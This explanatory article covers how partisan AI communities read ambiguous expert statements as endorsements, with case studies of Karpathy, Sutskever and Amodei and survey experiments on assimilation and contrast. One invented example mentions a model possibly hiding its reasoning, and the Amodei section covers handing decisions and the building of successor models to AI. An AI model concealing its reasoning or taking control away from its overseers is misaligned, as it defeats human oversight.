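# How Partisan Communities Read Ambiguous Expert Statements About AI as Endorsements

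## What does it mean to read an expert's statement as an endorsement?

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on experts, and experts often make statements that fit more than one side of the argument. Readers sometimes treat such a statement as an endorsement, meaning that they infer the expert holds a position the statement does not assert, and then count the expert's authority in favour of that position. Opposed groups can do this with the same words. Psychologists have studied parts of this process since at least the 1950s, mostly on topics other than AI.

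Suppose a researcher tells an interviewer, "The methods we have today will not give us safe superintelligence." Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can post that sentence with approval, and so can someone who fears that AI will kill everyone. Each of them takes four steps to read it as an endorsement, probably without noticing.

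| Step | The reader who suspects hype | The reader who fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What do the words mean? | Today's methods will not produce superintelligence. | Today's methods will produce superintelligence, and it will be dangerous. |
| What does the researcher believe? | The field is stuck. | The companies are close and cannot control what they are building. |
| Which side does that belief support? | The people who call AI a bubble | The people who want the companies to stop |
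| How much does her authority count? | A lot: she builds these systems and knows their limits. | A lot: she builds these systems and is still alarmed. |

Strictly speaking, the researcher has ruled out only that today's methods will produce a safe superintelligence. They might produce a dangerous one, or none at all. Each reader has picked one of these two possibilities and assumed she was predicting it.

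Even if the reader guesses the researcher's view correctly, the later steps can go wrong. A researcher who doubts that today's methods will reach superintelligence may still expect a better method within three years, in which case her doubt is weak support for the view that AI is a bubble. She may also know a great deal about training models and nothing special about the stock market, yet the reader who suspects hype treats her as an authority on both.

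An ambiguous statement here is one that fits two or more positions its audience regards as opposed. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong post, gives an example in which two experts agree that AI poses real risks the public does not understand. One means extinction while the other means propaganda and unfair refusals of loans, and within minutes they are accusing each other of wasting everyone's time.

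### The camps, and why they are not parties

A camp is a group of people who share a stance on AI. Four camps account for most of the quarrels over experts' words.

Enthusiasts expect enormous benefits and want faster development. Some called themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, a movement that grew on Twitter from late 2022 and opposed regulation. Sceptics think the industry oversells its products. The newsletter Understanding AI cites as examples Gary Marcus, who points to persistent errors and disappointing returns, and Ed Zitron, who expects OpenAI to collapse. People worried about catastrophe think advanced AI could escape human control and perhaps end humanity. Many of them came through LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning, or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Opponents of AI's use object to it whether or not it works,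 because of lost jobs, biased decisions, copied artwork or the electricity and water that data centres consume. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) describes a similar group, "resisters", who understand AI and want no part of it.

Other observers count the groups differently. The LessWrong post describes three sides: "doomers", "boosters" and "realists", the last of whom worry most about powerful people misusing AI. *AI discourse analyzed*, an exploratory study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used AI to sort about 740 accounts on X into five groups, starting from about 50 that the analyst picked by hand. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists six factions because her subject is American politics and the money in it. None of these counts covers everyone in the debate, and a different starting point would probably have produced a different number.

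The three-sided version shows that two sides agree against the third on almost every big question, which a longer list would hide. Doomers and realists agree that boosters play down serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a pressing worry. Boosters and doomers agree that human-level AI may be only years away. So an expert who answers only one of these questions will please two groups that otherwise dislike each other, and both will be tempted to think she is on their side.

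A camp is only a stance, which people can share without ever meeting. A partisan community is a group, online or offline, whose members identify with a camp and treat the other camps as opponents. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes something close to this: people who see AI as more than a product or a day job, who share assumptions and camaraderie, and who have events, funders or forums in common. It leaves out the influential view that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. Justen has a stake in the subject, since he works at a journalism centre whose funder is a major player in AI safety, but he criticises every tribe for selective attention, including the one nearest his funder.

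These communities also use different vocabulary. According to *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay from Schneier on Security, one faction talks about "safety", another about "ethics" or "integrity" and another about "security". A listener who knows these associations may assign an expert to a camp based on one of these words.

Individuals' views vary more than community labels suggest. People worried about catastrophe disagree bitterly over Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. Some see it as the cautious developer the world needs, and others as a hypocrite speeding up the danger. One person can also hold the typical feelings of two camps at once. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that many people find AI underwhelming in daily use and are terrified of where it is heading. An expert can feel both ways too, so asking whose side she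 is on is a bad way to read many expert statements.

The camps do not follow American party lines. In July 2025 allies of the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, tried to punish states for regulating AI. Justen recounts that Steve Bannon, the populist Trump ally, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed the proposal alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it lost by 99 votes to 1. Left-wing and right-wing populists were also on the same side over data centres. Gage reports that in the November 2026 midterms, voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Anthropic gave $40 million to a network that backed Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another.

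Each party is also divided over AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps among conservatives, with the most wary drawn from religious and populist circles. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation. The most likely reason is that AI touches several older loyalties at once. Many people on both the left and the right distrust large technology companies, and many hope for economic growth.

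Knowing someone's party still improves a guess about their camp, though plenty of guesses will be wrong. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

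### Misquotation, disagreement and fair inference

If a sceptic drops "safe" from "The methods we have today will not give us safe superintelligence", anyone can find the misquotation by checking the original interview. That check may find no error when someone reads a statement as an endorsement, because every quoted word may be correct. Clipping, or quoting only part of a statement, falls between the two. A post that quotes half of a two-part verdict contains only accurate words, but if the missing half would have ruled out the reader's conclusion, the effect is much the same as misquotation.

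Disagreeing with a statement is also different from reading it as an endorsement. An enthusiast who replies that today's methods *will* give us safe superintelligence has understood the researcher but thinks she is wrong.

Fair inference is harder to separate, because conversation requires all listeners to go beyond the literal words. Suppose the researcher had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Readers could then sensibly guess that she meant the dangerous future rather than the disappointing one, but not that she wants the companies to stop, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too.

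With no such background, a reader can only fall back on prior belief: what the reader already thought, before the statement, about the issue and about the speaker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows what happens next:

odds after the statement = odds before × (how likely a sceptic is to say it ÷ how likely a worried researcher is to say it)

If both kinds of researcher are equally likely to say the sentence, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A reader who assumed beforehand that four in five such researchers are sceptics should still think there is an 80% chance that this one is, and a reader who assumed one in five should stay at 20%. Neither has reasoned badly so far, but the first reader would be wrong to add the researcher to a list of experts who support scepticism, because the 80% came entirely from the reader's own assumption.

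Readers treat an expert's statement as an endorsement when they conclude that she supports a position without enough evidence that she does, and then use her authority to back it. They can do this in good faith.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Six kinds matter most for statements about AI. All the examples are invented.

- A word with two meanings: "AI safety needs far more money." People worried about catastrophe think of keeping superintelligence under control, while opponents of AI's use may think of deepfakes and biased hiring software.
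- An unstated scope: "AI agents failed most of the tasks." The speaker leaves out which agents, which tasks and what year. Understanding AI found a real example in a much-quoted 95% failure rate, which applied only to custom business tools.
- A missing baseline: "I'm one of the pessimists about how fast this is going." Pessimistic compared with whom? Among colleagues who expect human-level AI next year, a pessimist might say five years. To a sceptic, five years sounds wildly optimistic.
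- A hedge: "We can't rule out that the model was hiding its reasoning." The worried reader hears a warning, and the sceptic hears that the researchers found nothing.
- A conditional: "If progress continues at this rate, most office work will change within five years." Enthusiasts tend to drop the "if", and sceptics can treat it as the whole point.
- A mixed verdict: "These tools are astonishing, and I wouldn't let one do my taxes." Each camp can quote a half. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a verdict of this sort in 2025 when he praised coding agents and stressed how much work remained.

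The sentence about safe superintelligence is an example of unstated scope, since the researcher does not make clear how much her "not" covers. Real statements often combine several kinds of ambiguity. It is normal for a careful scientist to make a hedged conditional claim with no baseline. Some of these ambiguities come from sloppiness, but speakers often use hedges and conditionals to be accurate.

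### Why readers lean in different directions

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach as well as by the evidence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to be right, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. A person can have both at once. Researchers usually reserve the term for cases where the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal, and the review suggests that this becomes more likely as a belief becomes more central to someone's identity. Membership of a partisan community could make a belief about AI central in that way.

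Hutmacher and colleagues also caution that nobody can call a judgment biased without knowing what an unbiased one would look like. For an ambiguous quotation, a reader who applies Bayes' rule is a reasonable benchmark. Two people may reach opposite conclusions about the researcher because they started from different assumptions, so their disagreement does not prove that either was reasoning toward the conclusion they wanted.

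Assimilation and contrast describe the result, whatever caused it. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif defined assimilation as perceiving a position as closer to one's own than it is, and contrast as perceiving it as further away. Which one occurs depends on a person's latitude of acceptance, Sherif's term for the range of positions they find tolerable. People tend to perceive a message near the edge of that range as closer to their own position than it is, and a message well outside it as further away.

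So two sceptics may hear the invented researcher differently. One thinks AI is useful but overrated, accepts a wide range of positions, and takes her for an ally. Another thinks AI is worthless, hears the word "superintelligence" and takes her for a doomsayer. Both have read an endorsement into her sentence, but the second thinks she endorsed the opposing side.

Sherif found that strongly committed people placed middle-of-the-road statements mostly toward the extreme opposite their own, an attitude he summed up as "Those who are not definitely for us are against us". This complicates the popular picture of partisans who hear agreement everywhere. If the finding carries over to AI, the most committed partisans should be quicker to denounce an ambiguous expert than to claim her as an ally.

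Both terms are also used for changes in the listener's own opinion. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, imagined telling someone who expected peaceful atomic power in five years that experts thought it would take at least ten. The person might move to six or seven years, or might reject the experts and hold firmly to five. When people read a statement as an endorsement, their own opinion can stay the same while their impression of the expert's opinion changes.

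### Three parts of the process

Besides interpreting an expert's words, someone has to choose that expert from the hundreds who have spoken about AI, and someone has to pass the quotation on. Either step can produce a one-sided picture, even without biased interpretation. If a community's members read every statement fairly but follow only researchers they already like, they will collect accurate quotations but get a badly skewed idea of what the field thinks.

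People who share a quotation can also interpret it for their readers. If the sceptic posts the researcher's sentence under the caption "Even the people building it admit it's going nowhere", readers see that conclusion before the sentence itself and may never ask what else "will not give us safe superintelligence" could mean.

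## Which statements about AI have been read this way?

Three of the clearest examples come from Andrej Karpathy, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who each helped found a leading AI company. Each said something in an interview that others took as support for a position, and each later explained what he meant in a post on X. People also read charts this way, notably the testing organisation METR's chart of time horizons, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time.

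The explanations make these cases easy to study but also unrepresentative. A junior researcher whose words strangers twist on a forum may never find out, and nobody issues a correction after being understood. So the cases show that people sometimes read experts this way, but not how often. The readers on record are also mostly journalists, bloggers and executives, who write for an audience. Ordinary members of partisan communities may read such statements differently.

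A speaker's later explanation doesn't prove that anyone misread the original remark. A speaker who regrets a remark, or whose investors dislike it, has a reason to say he meant something milder. The original words are better evidence, and transcripts exist for Karpathy and Sutskever.

### Andrej Karpathy and the "decade of agents"

Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. In October 2025 he talked for more than two hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who titled the published transcript *AGI is still a decade away*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Karpathy means AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

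Patel began by asking why Karpathy expected a "decade of agents" rather than a "year of agents". An agent is an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Industry leaders, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy thought they were promising too much. He said he used early agents such as Claude and Codex every day and found them "extremely impressive", but that improving them would take about a decade.

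When Patel asked what would take a decade, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He suggested thinking of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", and said nobody would give one an employee's work yet because "they just don't work". He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and forgot what people told them. His estimate was an impression formed over some 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed and fail. He thought the problems were solvable but hard, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

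The other word that made headlines, "slop", came up about half an hour later, when the two men were discussing code. Karpathy had just written nanochat, a compact program for building a simple version of ChatGPT, and coding agents kept trying to replace his unusual design with a standard one. He complained that the industry was pretending the technology was amazing, "and it's not. It's slop." A few sentences later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work."

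Headline writers preferred the gloomier half, as in The Economic Times' *AGI is still a decade away, today's AI agents are slop* (2025). In Fortune, *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) presented the interview to employees afraid of losing their jobs. Its headline said agents would need "a decade before they even work". A day later, also in Fortune, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted a chief executive who had written on X that if this interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would.

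People also read Karpathy as siding with the sceptics. On 19 October, Miessler (2025) reported in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* that "many" took the interview to mean that Gary Marcus was right and that everyone who expected AGI within a few years had lost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected more reactions in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. In one, the technology podcast host John Coogan joked that Karpathy had popped the AI bubble and that it was time to invest in "food, water, shelter, and guns". He then wrote seriously that people who doubted AGI was near were feeling vindicated.

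Karpathy did think AGI was much further off than the industry claimed, and a sceptic could fairly quote him on that. The talk of a bubble is harder to defend. When Patel asked him directly whether the industry was building too much computing capacity, Karpathy recalled the telecommunications bubble of the late 1990s, but said he was "actually optimistic", wasn't convinced there was any overbuilding, and expected people to use everything the companies were building.

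Some people who worry about catastrophe see the same ten-year estimate as a reason for concern. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position of people who opposed the hype, since he thought a decade might not be enough time to prepare. He drew his own conclusion from Karpathy's estimate and didn't suggest that Karpathy shared it. Karpathy told Patel he had a different fear, that humanity would end up on the sidelines, like the idle humans in the film *WALL-E*.

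Karpathy posted his explanation on 18 October. He wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at an AI house party in San Francisco or on his readers' Twitter feeds, but "still quite optimistic" compared with the growing number of "AI deniers and skeptics". He also wrote that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

Both Fortune articles came out after that post, and Roytburg quoted from it. Her article also included Karpathy's remark that the models were amazing. Readers who finished it would have learned that he did not consider his forecast gloomy, but the headline still asked whether he had popped the bubble. Editors often write headlines, so she may not be to blame. Karpathy's prompt, public clarification did not prevent the reading.

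Other writers described Karpathy's position as he had described it himself. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*, distinguished him from Marcus, Ed Zitron and those "crying bubble". Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI thought Karpathy was frustrated with both extremes of the debate. Lee holds a middle position himself, so he too may have found the view he hoped to find, but in his case Karpathy's post confirms the reading. Schwarz, who works at the forecasting company FutureSearch, praised Karpathy for being neither a doomer nor a sceptic, though Schwarz said his own timeline was closer to the house parties'.

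Simon Willison and Karpathy had the same view of the technology but used the word "agent" differently, which caused most of the confusion. In *AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post with the same title as the interview, Willison (2025) wrote that he had accepted only the day before that 2025 was the year of agents. He then noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition. Willison called a program an agent if it was good at running tools in a loop, and he thought coding agents of that kind had already arrived. He agreed with Karpathy that no agent able to replace an employee and keep learning on the job would arrive in 2025.

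Coacci's headline included no definition, so a reader could easily have concluded that Codex didn't work, even though Karpathy was using such tools daily. But Karpathy's definition is the one that matters to an employee worried about her job, so this headline is a fairer summary than the one about the bubble. She may still have had reason to worry. Miessler accepted everything Karpathy said about the models' limits, but argued that companies would surround the models with other software until the whole system could replace a mediocre worker. He expected them to do this before 2028.

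"Pessimistic" also needs a baseline, so Karpathy's post compared his forecast with those of two groups. Mowshowitz calculated that if Karpathy's ten years was five to ten times the house-party figure, the party-goers expected AGI within one or two years. The people Mowshowitz followed mostly said four to ten years, which would put Karpathy only at the slow end of their range.

### Ilya Sutskever and the end of the "age of scaling"

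Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left to start the research company Safe Superintelligence. On 25 November 2025 Patel released an interview with him titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

Scaling means improving AI by using bigger models, more data and more computing power. In Sutskever's account, the years from 2012 to 2020 were an age of research, when people tried many ideas. From about 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled up one recipe, called pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. But the supply of text is finite, and the computers are already huge. Another hundredfold increase would make AI "different, for sure", Sutskever said, but he didn't think it would transform everything. Researchers would have to go back to looking for ideas, "just with big computers".

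Later he said more bluntly that what the companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", and then added, "It will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'." By "it" he meant an AI that learns as reliably as people do, which he expected in five to twenty years.

Marcus had argued against relying on scale for years, and that week he presented Sutskever as having belatedly come to agree with him. In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, he wrote that Sutskever was saying scaling was "flattening out", and added that essentially all of it was already in articles he had published in 2018 and 2022. He also listed Sutskever among prominent researchers who no longer believed that scale alone would be enough. Marcus drew on Sutskever's reputation by calling him "an icon of deep learning", and people tend to give extra weight to an insider's doubts.

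Sutskever and Marcus did hold similar views on the technical question. Sutskever had told Patel that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations. Marcus had said much the same for years, and both thought the field needed new ideas.

Sutskever's remarks gave much weaker support to Marcus's next argument, which was about money. Marcus estimated that the industry had spent about a trillion dollars on a detour. "If Sutskever and I are right", he wrote, only new ideas could earn back what the big technology companies had invested. But Sutskever had told Patel that even if the current approach stalled, the companies "could make a stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits. He also thought very rapid economic growth was possible once AI could learn as people do.

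A person worried about catastrophe could have quoted the same interview. Sutskever estimated that an AI that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. The month before, the forecaster Peter Wildeford had argued for major policy action because AI might transform the world, and possibly end humanity, also within 5 to 20 years.

Within days Sutskever posted an explanation. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling the current technology would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder described this as walking back his comments.

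At least one listener disagreed. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the interview, already recorded his view that a hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming AI. After the explanation appeared, the summary's author quoted that line and commented that the point "did come across to me when I watched the interview". The author had also written in the summary that Sutskever's remarks undermined the case for reaching AGI soon by scaling, but noted his optimism about solving the remaining problems. A sceptic could therefore welcome his doubts and still report the rest of his view accurately.

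The transcript mostly supports this listener. Sutskever had said that the technology would continue to improve and that it would lack something essential. The exception is the promise that progress "won't stall". When Patel asked him to imagine that the current approach "stalls out", Sutskever didn't object and began describing what "stalling out will look like". He had also said "peter out" unprompted. The Decoder therefore had grounds for calling this part a retreat.

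Sutskever's interests make the explanation a little more believable. He described Safe Superintelligence as "squarely an 'age of research' company", with a technical approach different from its rivals'. He would have benefited if investors had believed the rivals' approach was finished, but he told them it would keep working.

The confusion began with the word "scaling". Used broadly, it means using more computing power, so the end of scaling sounds like the point at which bigger computers stop helping. Sutskever was talking about the end of a period in which every company followed the same recipe. By then, companies were putting huge amounts of computing power into reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries a task and receives a score for how well it did. Sutskever said of this, "I wouldn't even call it scaling," though others would. He had also told Patel that the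 word "scaling" was powerful enough on its own to shape how people thought.

The word "age" probably misled people too. An age of scaling can end while companies continue to scale, just as people went on using bronze after the Bronze Age. Someone who had seen only the interview's title could easily have missed this.

### Dario Amodei and "life-critical" decisions

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. In this case, the people who saw a position in his words disagreed with it, and whether they misread him is still disputed.

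In a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times*, he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to "turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. On 25 November, Axios used the remark in a story about a quarrel among AI companies. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Critics said this would put people on a slippery slope towards losing their free will.

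Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had recently spoken in public, though neither named the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Mills introduced Amodei's remarks as examples of areas where he thought people would do best to step back. The four she listed are quite different kinds of claims.

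| Source of the remark | What Amodei said, as Mills reported it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* interview, February 2026 | People will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. | A preference, with no list of the decisions |
| CBS interview, February 2026 | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. | A conditional |
| Interview, November 2024 | AI systems will lead research projects and order humans around. | A prediction |
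| *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay | AI systems might distribute economic resources, perhaps on principles derived from human values. | One possible future |

Only the remark about life-critical cases plainly expresses a wish. The prediction about research could come from someone who dreads it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a similar distinction when Mills interviewed him about the expectation that humans will hand over control. He called it "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Taking a forecast for a recommendation is another way to misread an ambiguous statement, and people who talk about the future of AI for a living are particularly exposed to it.

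Mills also reported a contrasting remark from Amodei, who had said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trained its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Besides his interviews, her story drew on people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who told her that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This is much stronger evidence about the company's culture than about what Amodei meant by "life-critical".

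Amodei replied on X the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei mainly objected to Axios blurring the distinction between AI governing society, which he opposed, and an AI system completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He often favoured the latter because it could save lives, although he thought some automation might need to slow down or stop.

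He also compared government by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeated slogans about human agency without building anything different.

An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting, that the story "speaks for itself" and that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic. According to Castro, he had cited earlier essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight of AI. He therefore defended his overall record but did not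 explain the February remark.

Each side has a point, partly because they were arguing about claims of different strength. The body of the Axios story attributed to people at Anthropic the view that AI should take over "some decision-making power", and it included the February quotation from Amodei himself. The headline's phrase about free will was the critics' description of where this would lead. Amodei denied the headline, but he could do so and still want AI to make many decisions on which lives depend, which is roughly what the body of the story reported.

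Both sides had commercial interests. Wang and Altman sell products that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic had gone public only the week before, and on the day of Amodei's post its share price fell below its first-day level, so as chief executive he had good reason to sound reassuring.

If the critics misread Amodei, they made the error Sherif called contrast, placing him further from their own views than he was. Castro gives this some support, observing that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's and that the executives may differ less in practice than in rhetoric. But Amodei may have made the same error about his critics when he dismissed their concern for human agency as a slogan.

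The original remark is ambiguous in scope because "life-critical" covers very different decisions. Braking a car to avoid a child is a task, and few people would say that letting software do it surrenders free will. Deciding which patients get a scarce treatment is also life-critical, and it looks much more like governing. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks would easily separate these two examples, but it helps less with an autonomous weapon, whose task involves making the kind of decision many people want to reserve for humans.

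Amodei's post was similarly unclear about AI that builds its own successors. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", and that "we may want limits". He didn't say where the limits should be, so readers have to guess how much of the work he would hand over to Claude. The report also cited Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which said Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

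## Do readers bend ambiguous statements toward their own side?

Readers often bend ambiguous statements toward their own side, though usually not very far, and readers with strong feelings sometimes bend them the other way. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave the same numbers, words or video to people who disagreed with each other and compared their interpretations. The experiments dealt with climate change, the death penalty, government spending, a comedy show and a massacre in Beirut. Nobody ran one on Karpathy's interview, so we can't tell whether the sceptics who welcomed it read it differently from anyone else.

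Some of the best-known experiments measured how sound people found a piece of evidence, or whether they changed their own minds, but didn't ask what they thought the speaker believed.

### Filling in what the speaker left out

Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years doesn't indicate whether 6 years is as likely as 12, so listeners have to guess. In *At Home on the Range* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory gave people ranges for various quantities and asked whether all the values were equally likely, the middle ones were more likely, or the extremes were. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people split fairly evenly between "all equal" and "mostly in the middle", and a few chose the extremes. More numerate people leaned towards the middle.

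Giving people a best estimate doesn't always stop them from believing a different number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* includes a study in which Johnson and Slovic told Americans that a chemical in drinking water most likely gave them a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct.

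In 2017 Dieckmann, Gregory, Peters and Hartman reported two studies of how people interpret a range of values when they aren't told which values are likelier. To some extent, people's beliefs about global warming led them to imagine a distribution that fitted those beliefs. For example, someone who doubts the problem might look at a range that runs from mild to severe and suppose that the mild values are likelier. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it wasn't simply that people on one side were worse at maths. When the researchers used a graph to make the correct distribution clear, the effect shrank, and in one case it disappeared. People seem to have chosen the reading they preferred when the range allowed it, and mostly to have given it up once the graph ruled it out.

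The participants were judging a set of numbers, though, and didn't have to decide what the forecaster believed. Favouring the low end may also be an ordinary inference for someone with decent reasons to expect mild warming.

Words leave even more room for interpretation than ranges. Budescu and colleagues, whose work is also covered in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, asked people what they understood by the probability terms in reports from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but the typical participant put it between 65% and 75%. Answers varied widely, and the variation correlated with what people already believed about climate change. Of all the experiments here, this is the closest to an AI researcher's hedged warning, because it used scientists' own words. But people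 generally took the terms to be weaker than the scientists meant, so much of the misreading had nothing to do with taking sides.

### Guessing which side the speaker is on

On his television show *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit and rarely broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) tested whether conservatives and liberals understood the joke in the same way. They showed 332 American students a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviewed Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host he introduced as a "super liberal lefty", and asked them whether he meant what he said.

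The more conservative the students were, the more they thought Colbert only pretended to be joking and really meant his remarks about liberals. Conservative students were also more likely to think that he was socially conservative and disliked liberals. They also tended to call him a Republican, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny.

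These differences were real but modest. For each step from very liberal toward very conservative on a seven-point scale, students rated Colbert's own conservatism about 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale, so students at opposite ends would differ by roughly 0.7 of a point. Students who watched the show more often were less likely to think he was serious, even after the researchers allowed for ideology, so knowing the speaker seems to have protected them a little from misreading him.

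This result should be read with caution. Every student saw the same clip, and without a comparison group that heard Colbert state his views plainly, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the ambiguity. All the students took communication courses at one university, and only 14% called themselves Republicans. Students who agreed that "Stephen Colbert is a Republican" may also have been thinking of his character, who obviously was one. And since the show parodied conservative pundits, the liberals were broadly right. They may have understood the joke or preferred the reading that happened to be correct.

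The students' own opinions on whether journalists should travel with American troops in Iraq closely matched the opinions they attributed to Colbert. LaMarre and colleagues suggested that a comedian's perceived opinion might help form or strengthen a viewer's own. The match could as easily be due to assimilation, with the students assuming that Colbert agreed with them.

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) ran a much better controlled test in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*. In August 2007 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults. Each respondent chose one of seven positions on government services, from a large increase to a large decrease. Respondents later saw a candidate whose vague position was drawn as a bracket over three neighbouring positions, and guessed which of the three the candidate would take. Half saw the candidate's party, and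 the rest saw only a letter such as "A".

The researchers measured how far each guess leaned towards the respondent:

shift = (distance from the respondent to the middle of the bracket) − (distance from the respondent to the guess)

Suppose you want a large increase in services, which is position 1, and the candidate's bracket covers positions 1 to 3. The middle of the bracket, position 2, is one step away from you. If you guess that the candidate is at 1, your guess is zero steps away, so your shift is 1 − 0 = 1, which is assimilation. If you guess 3, your guess is two steps away, so your shift is 1 − 2 = −1, which is contrast. Nobody could shift a candidate by more than one step.

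| Who was guessing | Average shift | 95% confidence interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters, about their own party's candidate | +0.32 | 0.20 to 0.43 | 142 |
| Party supporters, about the other party's candidate | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.02 | 149 |
| Independents, about a candidate with a party label | +0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 194 |
| Party supporters, about a candidate with no label | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.02 | 316 |
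| Independents, about a candidate with no label | +0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 | 178 |

An average shift of 0.32 would result if about one supporter in three moved the candidate a full step closer and the others left the candidate in the middle. That is a substantial effect for so little information. The shift away from the opposing party's candidate was a third as large, and the data don't rule out zero. Without a party label, people placed the candidate almost exactly where a neutral reader would.

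Voters in Tomz and Van Houweling's survey were optimistic about vague candidates only when the candidates belonged to their own party. The null result for unlabelled candidates is evidence against the popular idea that people hear agreement in anything vague. Tomz and Van Houweling had thought voters might be optimistic about any vague candidate because of the "false consensus effect", psychologists' finding that people overestimate how many others share their views. Part of the shift may be sensible guesswork, since a party label gives voters information about what a candidate wants.

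The researchers then checked whether vagueness changed people's choices. They showed some respondents a pair of candidates with precise positions and, separately, the same pair with their own party's candidate made vague. Of 114 people, 14 preferred the other party's candidate when both were precise, and half of those switched to their own party's candidate when that candidate became vague. Only one of the other 100 switched away. Among people from the opposing party, the vague candidate gained four supporters and lost four. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the pattern in the guesses. Vagueness helped the candidate within the party and did no net harm among opponents.

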